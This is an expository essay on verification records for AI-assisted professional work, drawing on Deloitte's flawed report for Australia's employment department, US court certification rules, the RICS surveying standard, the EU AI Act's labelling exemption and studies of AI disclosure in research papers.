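# Recording how AI-assisted professional work was checked

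## What a record of checking is, and how it differs from a disclosure of AI use

Lawyers, surveyors, doctors, consultants and researchers use AI to search, summarise, calculate and draft. Some of them add a *disclosure of AI use* to the finished work, which states that someone used AI and usually for which tasks. A *verification record* states who checked what in the work, how, when and with what result, and what nobody checked. Clients and readers sometimes get a disclosure but seldom get a verification record. A consulting report from 2025 is a good first example because the people involved spent two months writing letters about both.

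### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework consists of the rules and IT system the government uses to suspend or cancel welfare payments to job seekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. The department published it online on 14 August, according to its secretary's statement to Region.

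Before that, on 1 July, a department officer had emailed Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues" in the footnotes, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released the email. The check was no help in finding the cited books that turned out not to exist, because the published footnotes had no links for them.

On 22 August a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review*, following up an academic's concerns, asked about four works. The legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had confirmed that two books under her name did not exist. An article under Carolyn Adams's name could not be found, and one by Terry Carney had the wrong title. Deloitte replied to the department that evening with corrections for the four works and an assurance that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five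 days later the journalist asked about a quotation that Deloitte had attributed to a Federal Court judge, with paragraph numbers. The quotation does not appear in the court's orders. Deloitte had given an assurance about the whole report without indicating in its letter how much of the report anyone had looked at.

Deloitte then disclosed, in a letter of 2 September released by the Department of Finance (2025), that its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, at the end of the project to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte wrote that staff had reviewed the output, correcting some errors and missing others. The employment department, which had approved AI for analysing computer code, objected that nobody had told it about this cause of the errors. In its reply, part of a second set of letters (Department of Employment and Workplace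 Relations, 2025), it asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11 and to provide a publishable statement on how it had verified the citations.

It got the money. On the verification, Deloitte answered on 26 September that its chief risk officer had directed a "comprehensive independent review", and listed the kinds of correction that followed. The letter leaves out who opened which source and what counted as a pass. In October the firm's chief executive apologised, and Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". That is hard to reconcile with the September letter, in which Deloitte said staff had reviewed the output in line with training and policy. The two statements could both be true if someone read the output but skipped part of the procedure. A list of the citations that someone had opened, with dates, would settle the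 question. The released letters contain no such list, though Deloitte may hold one internally.

The corrected version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) does disclose AI use. Its methodology chapter names a tool chain built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Deloitte used to help map the system's code to its requirements. Neither that chapter nor the note on page 2 about the corrections mentions the tools that completed the citations. A reader who used the disclosure to decide where to look for errors would therefore inspect the code analysis, but the errors that started the affair were in the footnotes and the court case. Page 2 also warns that Deloitte had not tried to verify its sources independently unless otherwise noted.

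The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced this version too, on 3 February 2026, with one that addressed "identified corrections", according to the web page for its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). By then, officials had told senators that the finance department had begun reviewing Deloitte's place on the government's list of approved suppliers, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

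### Used, checked, right

Whether anyone used AI, whether anyone checked the output, and whether the output is right are separate questions. For Deloitte's citations, the answers are yes, somewhat (the firm has given two accounts), and often no. But any combination is possible. People invented and garbled references long before language models, and an AI summary that nobody reads may happen to be accurate. A disclosure covers only the first question. It gives a reader some reason to worry or relax about the other two, but it doesn't show whether anyone checked the output or whether the output is right.

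A team can also fail to disclose AI use that it should have disclosed because it has not checked the output. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), a consultation paper for a planned standard covering research articles, proposes that authors disclose AI use that substantively shapes the work, but generally not minor uses such as spellchecking or formatting. Deloitte described both of its undisclosed uses as "publishing related tasks". Under such a rule, a team that believes it is formatting will, in good faith, disclose nothing. The exemption applies only where the AI does not affect meaning, and the proposed list of tasks includes rewriting reference lists, but the team finds out whether the meaning changed by comparing the output with the sources.

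The same paper gives sample statements about checking that range from nearly empty to fairly informative. The emptiest is "The authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content." This is an *attestation*, a signed or ticked statement that someone did something, without further evidence. In a stricter version, at least two authors review everything and verify it against primary sources, but a reader still has nothing to inspect. In a more descriptive sample, a named author compares every cited study with the original publication to confirm that the article represents the study's findings correctly. This identifies the person, the claims and the kind of check, but omits the date, what the author found, and the details somebody else would need to repeat the check.

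### The parts of a record

An invented example will carry the argument from here on. An analyst at a small consultancy uses an AI model to draft a market report for a client who is deciding whether to start selling a product. The report contains 200 factual claims, 40 of them citations, and one regression, a statistical model that here estimates how sales respond to price. A *claim* is one statement in the work that can be true or false, such as a citation, a figure or a conclusion. An entry in the verification record might look like this:

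| Part of the record | Entry for one claim in the market report |
|---|---|
| The claim | Claim 112: sales rose 14% last year, with a citation to a trade association's yearbook |
| The kind of check | Opened the yearbook and compared the figure on the cited page |
| The person or system that checked | A second analyst, who had not drafted the passage |
| Time and version | 3 March, draft 4 |
| The result | The yearbook has 11%; the analyst corrected the figure |
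| The evidence kept | A copy of the yearbook page, and the tracked change in draft 5 |
| What stayed unchecked | Whether the association counts imports |

Two numbers summarise these entries. *Coverage* is the share of the claims that someone checked. If the consultancy checks only the 40 citations out of 200 claims, coverage is 20%. The *detection rate* is the share of the errors in the checked material that a given kind of check finds. If 10 of those 40 citations contain an error and the check catches 6, the detection rate is 60%. The consultancy can calculate coverage from its own record, but somebody has to measure the detection rate separately because the record doesn't include the errors that the check missed.

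The Deloitte papers are a decent argument for recording most of the seven parts, even for a single percentage, where all seven may look excessive. The papers include something close to a verification record, compiled after the fact and apparently by department staff. It is a table with a row for each source in the footnotes and columns for the page, the finding, notes and a link. In the portion on the final report, more than forty rows have the finding "Review required", for faults ranging from an article that does not exist to a publication year that is off by one.

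The table is useful, and far more than Deloitte offered in its letters, but it has no column for the checker, the date or the kind of check. Five footnotes cite an ombudsman's report as number 3 of 2017, when it should be number 2. The error is flagged in three of the rows, but the other two are marked "Accurate". Two people may have divided up the rows, or one person may have compared the details in some rows and only confirmed in others that the report existed. The table doesn't show which. Some interview records are marked accurate with a note that they are on file and not public, so it is unclear whether anyone read them. Several notes mention web pages that changed after Deloitte's report came out, so an undated check may have been made against a different text from the one the author cited. In one row, the checker did note being unable to get hold of the paper, which is the kind of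 information that belongs in the last part of a record.

The kind of check matters most where a citation appears to have been corrected. Deloitte cited one of the nonexistent Crawford books in six footnotes of its final report, with various page numbers. Its list of corrections replaces all six citations with the same real book chapter, without page numbers. Checking that the chapter exists does not establish that it supports the six sentences it is now cited for. A person has to read both to determine that.

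Provenance and audit trails are often mistaken for verification records. *Provenance* is the documented history of where a thing came from and what people or software did to it. An *audit trail* is a time-ordered log of actions, kept so that others can later reconstruct what happened. The market report's provenance might show a client that a model drafted the third chapter and an analyst edited it, and the audit trail might show that the analyst had the yearbook open for four minutes on 3 March. Neither establishes whether the analyst compared the figures, though either could serve as evidence in a verification record that does.

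### What a record is for

People want such records for at least five reasons, which can conflict. One is to prompt the worker to check. An analyst who has to fill in a row for claim 112 may open the yearbook for that reason alone. Another is to let a gatekeeper, meaning anyone with the power to send the work back, intervene. The department could have done so in the first days of July 2025, when its staff were still sending comments on the draft. If Deloitte had attached a list with "not opened" beside the Crawford books, someone might have asked about them.

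A third use of a record is to support later re-checks. When the journalist's questions arrived, the department had no list of earlier checks and had to begin at footnote 1. A fourth use is to establish responsibility through a name and a date. Deloitte's two accounts of its own review leave that responsibility unclear. Finally, a record can help readers judge how far to rely on a figure, but they will not read 200 rows to find out.

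A consultancy that designs its record for one of these purposes can easily make it unsuitable for another. Full detail helps someone re-checking the work but overwhelms other readers. If managers or courts will use the record to assign blame, its author has a motive to keep it vague and safe. Participants in the first round of Weaver and colleagues' ongoing consultation wanted disclosure to encourage reflection, and did not want an instrument for policing or a "box-ticking exercise". Some people also object that documenting verification at all would be a disproportionate burden. Whether they are right depends on how much good the documentation does.

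### What a form can improve

The best evidence on that comes from medicine and animal research, where journals have for decades asked authors to fill in forms. A *reporting checklist* is a list of items that an author must report. The best known is CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, which a group of trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors first published in 1996. It covers randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. Published reports often left out how the researchers had done this and whether the doctors enrolling patients could foresee the next assignment, so readers could not tell whether a trial was sound. A doctor who could foresee the next assignment could steer sicker patients into one group, making the comparison unfair.

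ARRIVE (Animal Research: Reporting of In Vivo Experiments) followed in 2010, published by a British centre that works to reduce and refine the use of animals in research. Its authors had a similar complaint. In 2009, Carol Kilkenny and colleagues had surveyed 271 published animal studies and found no sign in nearly nine out of ten that the researchers had allocated animals to groups at random.

Both checklists address missing information. They aim most directly at *completeness of reporting*, the share of required items that a paper reports, which differs from whether the findings are right. If the doctors in a trial could see every assignment in advance and the paper reports this plainly, it meets the CONSORT item in full. But the disclosure doesn't change how the trial was run or make its result less biased. The researchers might run their next trial differently because they know they will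 be asked, which would improve its conduct. Even then, the result might not be closer to the truth, since a well-run trial can go wrong in other ways.

A form can therefore improve reporting, conduct or correctness without improving the others, or it can improve none of them. *Box-ticking* is completing a form so that it satisfies the rule, without doing or changing the work that the form describes. The usual proposed remedy is *enforcement*, in which someone other than the author compares the completed form with the work and can send it back.

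Each kind of gain also requires different evidence. To find out whether a form made the consultancy's reports more complete, a researcher can read them and count the items. To find out whether it changed the analysts' conduct, the researcher needs some trace of what they did, such as a log or an observer in the room. To find out whether it made the reports more correct, the researcher has to go back to the yearbooks and rerun the regression.

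## What courts, professions, journals and the EU now require

Courts, professional bodies, journals and the EU have all written rules on AI-assisted work in the past few years. Most of these rules require people to check what the AI produced, but far fewer require anyone to record what the checking involved. Even a rule with heavy penalties for fake citations usually produces only one signed sentence as evidence of checking, or no evidence at all.

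A rule can require a record of whether AI was used, whether someone checked the work, how they checked it, who they were, and what the check left unresolved. Most current rules require no more than the first two.

### Records of AI use

Medical journals mainly ask for disclosure of AI use. Many follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in an update announced in January (ICMJE, 2026). Under the section's opening part, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors, reviewers and editors should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. *Use of AI by Authors* adds that authors should describe how they used it in both the cover letter and the paper. They should also carefully review and edit the output, since it can be wrong, incomplete or biased, but the section doesn't require them to report doing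 so.

The penalties also focus more on disclosure than on checking. Journals may treat a failure to disclose AI use as misconduct, so an author who checks every AI-drafted sentence against the sources but forgets to mention the tool could be accused of it. An author who discloses the tool but checks nothing has ignored the advice to review, yet the submission would look complete unless somebody found an error.

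Some American courts have similar disclosure rules. In the Northern District of Texas, a brief must disclose the use of generative AI on its first page, as Yeary (2026) reports in a roundup of court orders. Judge Kang, whose order is also in the roundup, instead requires lawyers to keep records of every prompt they submit, so that they can show they followed the order, which also covers confidentiality. Kang does not require a certificate that a human proofread the result, though Yeary reads the order to mean that a human is expected to. Saved prompts are a record of provenance, so they might show that a lawyer asked a model for cases on a point of law, but they wouldn't show whether the lawyer then read the cases.

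A missing AI disclosure is also ambiguous. Weaver and colleagues, in their consultation on a standard for research articles, list four things it can mean today: the authors used no AI, used it in ways they considered minor, used it substantially without disclosing it, or never thought about the question. Weaver and colleagues therefore ask whether journals should require a statement even from authors with nothing to disclose, as many do for conflicts of interest. Such a rule would remove some of the ambiguity, but it would also add work for authors, reviewers and publishers, might stigmatise AI by singling it out, and could stop being useful once AI use is routine.

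A federal judge in Colorado requires the equivalent from lawyers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires every filing to have a certificate about the use or non-use of generative AI. The order also covers checking, which the journals' rule does not.

### Signatures that someone checked

Everyone who helped draft the filing has to sign the Colorado certificate. If any of them used AI, each certifies that the citations refer to real cases and that "the filer or another human" personally reviewed the AI-drafted language for accuracy, including any that a person later edited. The order includes sample wording that lawyers can adapt.

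This is a fairly demanding attestation, but the signatures identify the people who drafted the filing, and the reviewer may be someone else whom the certificate need not name. The part about citations is also narrow, because a real case, like Deloitte's replacement book chapter, may not support the sentence that cites it. The review for accuracy should catch that, but the certificate doesn't show whether the reviewer opened the case or only read the brief and found it plausible.

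A litigant challenged even this limited requirement, arguing among other things that it intruded on work product (protected material a party prepares for a case) and amounted to legislating from the bench. The judge found the arguments without merit, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors. The work-product argument would be harder to dismiss if a court demanded a full verification record, because a list of the authorities a lawyer opened, doubted and dropped would give opponents a good idea of where the lawyer thinks the case is weak.

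The Tenth Circuit in Denver, the federal appeals court above that judge, has now adopted its own certificate. The court published its new rules on 20 November 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (Tenth Circuit, *FRAP and Local Rules*). Lawyers and people who represent themselves will have to certify that a human verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). If they break the rule, the court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, affirm the decision under appeal, or dismiss the appeal. It can also fine the offender or make them pay some of the other side's legal fees.

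A certificate that mentions quotations is useful because it at least reminds the signer to check them against the case texts. Colorado Politics (2026) reported that an attorney cited seven nonexistent cases to the Tenth Circuit. The attorney had asked ChatGPT for a case from that court to support an argument, and it produced a convincing case name with a made-up argument. In an apology to the court, the attorney admitted not comparing the quotations with the actual case texts.

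The proposal that the court released for comment in September was broader. It covered the existence of the authorities, the accuracy of the quotations, the reliability of the citations and legal analysis, and compliance with procedural and ethical rules, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on Reuters. Henderson's account of the adopted rule mentions only authorities and quotations. If the court did drop the legal analysis, it kept the claims that a second person could most easily re-check, because competent lawyers can disagree about whether an analysis is sound but not about whether a case exists.

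Lawyers reasonably object to all such certificates because they already have to check their filings. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, proposed a rule that would have required lawyers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had reviewed "all generated text, including all citations and legal analysis", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*. The court dropped the proposal in 2024 after lawyers argued that the existing rules were enough.

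In December 2025, with no AI rule in place, the Tenth Circuit (2025) ruled against a litigant and, in the alternative, dismissed the appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI. So the duty to check and the harshest penalty for failing to do so both predate the court's new certificate. The certificate adds a statement to sign and, InternetUA reports, two further penalties: treating the issue as waived and striking the document. The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers must already verify their filings but that the court keeps receiving unverified AI-made ones. The case for the certificate is therefore that signing it will change what lawyers do, which experiments on signatures could test.

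Florida requires lawyers to certify their citations whether or not they used AI. Since 15 June 2026, they have had to certify that the rulings they cite exist and that they have referenced them accurately (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*). The requirement, in Rule 2.515(d)(2), applies to all cited legal authorities (Mills, 2026, *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515*). The state's supreme court wrote that local courts' separate orders on AI had produced a "patchwork" of disclosure and certification duties.

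Florida's choice has two advantages for anyone designing a record. A lawyer who must certify every citation doesn't first have to decide whether a search engine with AI summaries counts as AI. The certificate also covers citations that a person got wrong.

In June 2026, Connecticut's state judges set a broader requirement that filers independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence produced by generative AI. They threatened sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Law360's summary does not mention a certificate. A duty to verify may be just as effective without one, but a lawyer can then fulfil it without leaving any record of the check. Pennsylvania may also require filers to verify AI-generated citations, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court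 filers to verify AI-generated citations* (2026).

The New York State Bar Association's delegates approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October. One guideline covers diligence and the verification of AI-assisted work, and another covers communication, disclosure and consent. Separating them is sensible because a lawyer can owe a client a careful check whether or not the lawyer owes anyone a disclosure.

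Courts have also begun to face the question of who should do the checking. The title of a July 2026 post on Reason's The Volokh Conspiracy gives one answer: *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal*. If a certificate mentions only "another human", a reader could not tell whether a lawyer or a paralegal had done the check.

Fake citations may be declining for reasons other than certificate requirements. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations, had counted more than 1,500 worldwide by June 2026, according to Rabb. Henderson reports that Charlotin has seen fewer this year and credits greater awareness and better models. Florida's certificate requirement is probably too recent to explain much of the decline, and the Tenth Circuit's has not taken effect.

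### A written decision on reliability

Surveyors have to write down much more than lawyers do. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) regulates people who value property, inspect buildings and manage construction costs. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), has applied to members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary cases.

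The standard applies when the output of an AI system has a material impact on a surveying service. Such outputs include a summary of documents that a surveyor relies on in a report, the significant parts of an opinion, or a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault. The surveyor or firm must then use knowledge, skills, experience and "professional scepticism" to decide whether the output is reliable, and must put the decision in writing.

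Suppose a surveyor valuing a shopping centre has an AI model summarise 30 leases. The left column below lists the elements RICS requires in the decision, and the entries in the right column are invented.

| Required element | Entry for the lease summaries |
|---|---|
| Relevant assumptions | The scanned leases are complete and legible |
| Key areas of concern, including any underlying datasets | The summaries may miss later changes to the leases |
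| The reason for each concern | Landlord and tenants agreed some changes in separate letters |
| Whether anything could lessen each concern | A surveyor could read the letters for the ten largest tenants |
| The effect on overall reliability, with a conclusion on whether the output can reasonably serve its purpose | Usable for floor areas and start dates; not usable for current rents without the letters |

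A client who read this would know where the summaries are likely to be wrong, which no court certificate shows. But the fourth element only requires the surveyor to record what could lessen a worry, such as reading the letters. It doesn't require a record of whether anybody read them, though a careful surveyor would add one. The listed elements also omit the date, the version of the output and any errors found. A surveyor could write a thoughtful reliability decision from general knowledge of the tool without comparing a single summary with its lease.

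A named, appropriately qualified surveyor must prepare the decision or supervise its preparation, and must accept responsibility for its use. This makes clear who is responsible for the output, which Deloitte's letters left unclear, though the named surveyor may not be the person who looked at it. The rule is also rare in ensuring that the client learns of a failed check. If the decision is that the output cannot reasonably serve its purpose, the surveyor or firm must tell the client so in writing, with the reasoning or a summary of it.

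Firms that automate outputs or produce them in bulk, such as hundreds of valuations from one system, generally need not write a decision for each, because RICS considers that unnecessary and disproportionate. They must instead scrutinise a random selection of outputs at regular intervals, a check known as randomised dip sampling. Random selection prevents staff from choosing the easy ones. The standard lets each firm set the sample size, the interval and the tolerable number of errors, so two firms could both comply while one examines far more of its output than the other.

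A member who determines that AI will have a material impact must record that determination and the reasoning behind it, but the standard does not require the same of a member who concludes that the impact is immaterial. Deloitte thought of its citation tools as help with publishing, and a surveyor who made a similar misjudgement would leave no record for anyone to review.

RICS requires firms to tell clients in writing, before using AI, when and for what purpose they will use it. Firms keep their decisions about reliability in their own files, but must be able to supply written information about them on request.

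### Review in place of a label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has required organisations to label text they used AI to generate or alter if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. They do not have to label it if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

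The rule covers investor information on a listed company's website. It would probably also cover a report like Deloitte's, which was about a public service and available on a government website, if an EU government published it. It doesn't cover a consultant's unpublished advice to a client, so the analyst's market report needs no label while the client keeps it private.

In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) set fairly strict standards for the exemption from labelling. Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds and exercises that authority in practice. Spellchecking, automated review, cursory approval and merely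 having an editorial policy do not qualify. An article still needs a label if one AI system writes it, another reviews and edits it, and a human then corrects the grammar.

The exemption also lapses if someone uses AI to change the substance after the human has signed off, so a publisher has to know which version the reviewer approved and when. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that the guidelines are not binding but are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the Act. Fines for breaking the labelling duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

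The first draft of an accompanying code of practice, from December 2025, would have created the necessary record by requiring a publisher claiming the exemption to document the person with editorial responsibility, the review measures applied, the date of approval and the final approved version, according to Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content*. Without those documents, the publisher would have had to label the text. The law firm Cooley's summary, *EU AI Act* (2025), describes the requirement as specific logs identifying the human reviewer and the date of approval.

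The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), published in June 2026, dropped this. It calls for signatories to have a general policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and an overview of the staff and procedures that ensure adequate review. This does not entail "having to document individual instances of human review or editorial ...", though signatories may record more. Media companies that already work under editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

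If a reader complained about an unlabelled article, the publisher would have looked up that article's approval date, version and measures under the first draft, whereas the final code lets it produce only a policy and the name of an editor. Under the Commission's guidelines, a policy alone does not qualify a publisher for the exemption. A publisher can therefore comply fully with the code and have no evidence about whether anyone reviewed that article.

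In practice the policy may be enough. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* reports that the Commission and the European AI Board have recognised the voluntary code as an appropriate way to show compliance. Under the Commission's guidelines, authorities will focus their supervision of signatories on whether they carry out the code's measures. Publishers that do not sign must show compliance in other ways and will probably face more questions.

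Under the draft, a newsroom that puts an AI summary on every article would have needed a log entry for each, and this burden is the most likely reason the requirement was dropped. The final text also protects editorial independence and journalists' sources, which detailed review logs might expose. But the draft required only four short items, and publishing software often stores the approver, date and version anyway. Dropping the requirement probably saved little work, and it removed the only record tied to a particular text.

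Readers cannot tell whether an unlabelled article was written by a human, written by AI and fact-checked by an expert, or written by AI and left unlabelled by a publisher that ignored the law.

### The missing method and limits

The table compares what the main rules require people to record. It marks a rule "no" if the rule requires checking but not a record of the check.

| Rule or draft | AI use | Fact of a check | Method | Named person | Limits |
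|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, January 2026 | Tool, purpose and manner of use | No | No | No | No |
| Colorado judge's order | Use or non-use | Yes | No | All drafters sign; the reviewer may be someone else | No |
| Florida Rule 2.515 | None reported | Yes, for cited authorities | No | The filer | No |
| Tenth Circuit, from January 2027 | Implied by the certificate | Yes, for authorities and quotations | No | The filer | No |
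| RICS, March 2026 | To the client, in advance | A reasoned decision on reliability | Only what could lessen a concern | A responsible surveyor | Yes, as areas of concern |
| EU code, first draft | A label, unless the publisher documents the review | Yes, for each text | Review measures applied | The person with editorial responsibility | No |
| EU code, final | A label, unless a human reviewed the text | No, only a general policy | General procedures | Whoever holds editorial responsibility | No |

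The consultation by Weaver and colleagues might lead to a rule that fills the emptier columns. The International Science Council, a worldwide body of scientific organisations, supports the project, whose second of three rounds ran from July to October 2026. At a session of the World Conference on Research Integrity, participants had ranked the verification of AI outputs as the most serious accountability risk. The consultation asks how desirable it is for authors to report each of these:

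- the risks they considered and reduced
- the parts of the work that humans reviewed, verified or corrected
- how they compared sources, claims and data with reliable originals
- what they could not fully check
- whether they kept prompts, logs or audit trails, and who can see them
- who was responsible for overseeing each use of AI

This is almost a verification record, but it lacks the date and the version of the draft. The EU's rule on edits after sign-off is a good reason to add them.

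The sample statements in the consultation are less ambitious than the list. The generic one attests only that the content was reviewed. The rigorous one states that two reviewers checked the content, that the authors benchmarked it "where applicable", and that all co-authors approved it. An author can paste the rigorous statement into a manuscript just as easily, and a reader cannot tell whether any benchmark was applicable.

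The two descriptive samples are better. In one, Author A reran all the analyses with established scripts and validated the results against the raw data. Author B compared the AI-assisted interpretations with known properties of the materials and with earlier studies, and the authors kept only the results that passed. The other sample includes the comparison of citations with the original publications, but also says that Author X revised AI-generated survey questions to remove biased wording. The team then piloted the survey and corrected questions that participants had understood differently from what the AI's wording suggested. Statements this specific are hard to reuse in another paper. Someone could ask Author A for the scripts, and an author who had run none would have lied about a specific check.

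The consultation asks about the limits of verification, but its model statements all describe success, and none mentions anything left unchecked. Authors tend to imitate the examples they are given, so if a standard included only these samples, very few authors would probably admit to leaving something unchecked.

The consultation also asks about a simpler alternative, a general statement that the authors take full responsibility for the work. Supporters think this would prompt reflection and, because it is public, would be stronger than a box ticked for an editor. Critics reply that authors already accept responsibility when they submit, so another generic sentence would become box-ticking. The critics seem right about checking, since an author can sincerely accept responsibility for a paper whose references nobody has opened.

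Supporters of documenting the checks want authors to describe how they validated the output and reduced the risks, so that readers can see how humans stayed accountable. Whether this is a disproportionate burden, as opponents fear, depends largely on the level of detail. The descriptive samples are only two or three sentences each and take minutes to write once somebody has done the checks. Filling in a row for each of 200 claims would take much longer.

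It also depends on where the detail has to go. The consultation's options include the article, a separate statement, a repository, and a file that authors release on request or only to investigators. For reliability decisions, RICS has already chosen a file released on request. This spares readers the detail, but it works only if someone asks for the file.

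## How AI disclosures are written and received

Weaver and colleagues are still consulting on their standard, so for now authors mostly decide for themselves what a disclosure of AI use should contain. Computer scientists have written enough disclosures to compare with what readers want. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) reviewed the policies of 65 leading conferences, surveyed 109 researchers and analysed 13,867 disclosures.

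### What readers want and what authors write

Of the 65 conferences, 35 had a disclosure policy, and 29 of those borrowed heavily from a professional society's policy, most often that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The ACM requires authors to disclose AI-generated content fully and suggests a sentence saying that ChatGPT generated sections of the work, including "text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." An author who copied this sentence unchanged would tell readers that any part of the paper might have come from ChatGPT. Mohapatra and Pruthi read four societies' policies, and none tells authors which details to include.

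The survey respondents rated whether AI use should be disclosed for 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always). The average rating was 2.95, but opinions varied widely. Generating synthetic data (artificial data that stands in for real observations) scored 4.02. Finding relevant literature scored only 2.46, and formatting references was also near the bottom. Deloitte used AI to complete and format its citations, which many of these respondents might have seen little need to disclose.

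Respondents also rated the need to disclose each task for an author who does most of the work and closely verifies the AI's output, and for one who leaves most of the work to the AI and checks it loosely. The rated need was 0.44 points lower for the careful author, and 0.49 points higher for the other, than when the survey gave no such information. This difference makes sense if somebody knows how carefully the author worked, but authors judge their own care, and those who overestimate it will disclose too little.

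When Mohapatra and Pruthi asked what a disclosure should contain, 71% of respondents chose a declaration that the authors take responsibility, and 62% chose the extent of human oversight. Fewer than half wanted the name of the model. The respondents were volunteers, and about half had less than a year's experience reviewing papers, so more experienced reviewers may want something else.

The disclosures came from two conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). Disclosure statements appeared in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025. Only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones included a declaration of responsibility. Almost half of the ICLR statements listed tasks the authors had not used AI for, which respondents considered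 the least necessary detail. Authors probably include it because it makes the AI's role look small.

Mohapatra and Pruthi used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to find and label the statements. On 100 test papers, it found the same statements as human readers. On 100 statements that three researchers had labelled, its F1 score was 96.5% for details such as responsibility and 90.6% for tasks. F1 falls when the model misses a label or adds a wrong one. These scores are high enough to trust a gap as wide as 71% against 2%, but small differences between rare tasks could easily come from labelling errors.

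The instructions to Gemini also affect what the numbers mean. Mohapatra and Pruthi told it to include ICLR statements in which authors wrote that they had used no AI, so the share of papers whose authors reported using AI is probably below 64%. They also told it to skip AI use mentioned only in the body of the paper, such as the methods section, where synthetic data would naturally be described. Only 2.1% of ICLR statements mention synthetic data, while 96.5% mention editing the paper, but this doesn't show that authors hide the more serious uses, since they may describe them in the body and polishing text is far more common. The labels also capture only what authors wrote. If authors write that two people verified all the code, Gemini can label that as human oversight but can't check whether they did.

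One three-paragraph disclosure appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. In it, the authors say that AI only polished the language and did not contribute to the ideas or analysis, and they accept full responsibility. The papers didn't share authors, although Mohapatra and Pruthi had suspected they did. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged the statement as AI-generated, so many authors probably asked a chatbot to write their disclosure.

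Mohapatra and Pruthi note that this statement contains every detail readers expect, which would make it one of the best in the sample. It might be true of all 95 papers. But readers can't learn from it how anyone checked a particular paper, and a conference that scored disclosures by completeness would rate it highly.

Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template that could partly prevent this. Authors would have to disclose whether they used AI to generate synthetic data, develop theories or propose hypotheses, the three tasks that scored at least 3.5 in the survey. The template then has the statement "We have reviewed all AI-assisted work", with space for details, such as that two authors tested the code. It ends with a declaration of responsibility.

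The most valuable part of the template is the space to elaborate because it is meant for describing a specific check, though an author could fill it with another stock phrase. The template's weakness is that finding literature and formatting references are optional entries in its list of tasks, so an author could complete it without mentioning the AI that produced the citations.

### AI use that authors don't declare

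Medical authors disclose AI use much less than computer scientists do. BMJ Group, which publishes the *British Medical Journal*, made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues report that of 25,114 manuscripts the group's journals received between then and November, 5.7% disclosed AI use. They contrast this with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers reported using AI. The comparison somewhat exaggerates under-reporting, because a researcher who uses AI may not have used it for a particular manuscript. Still, Weaver and colleagues treat under-reporting as established, citing a 2026 article by Khan in the *BMJ*.

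The JAMA Network, another medical publisher, requires authors to answer questions about AI when they submit a manuscript, so an author who used it can't overlook the issue. Even so, *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that authors declared AI use in only 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts. The share rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

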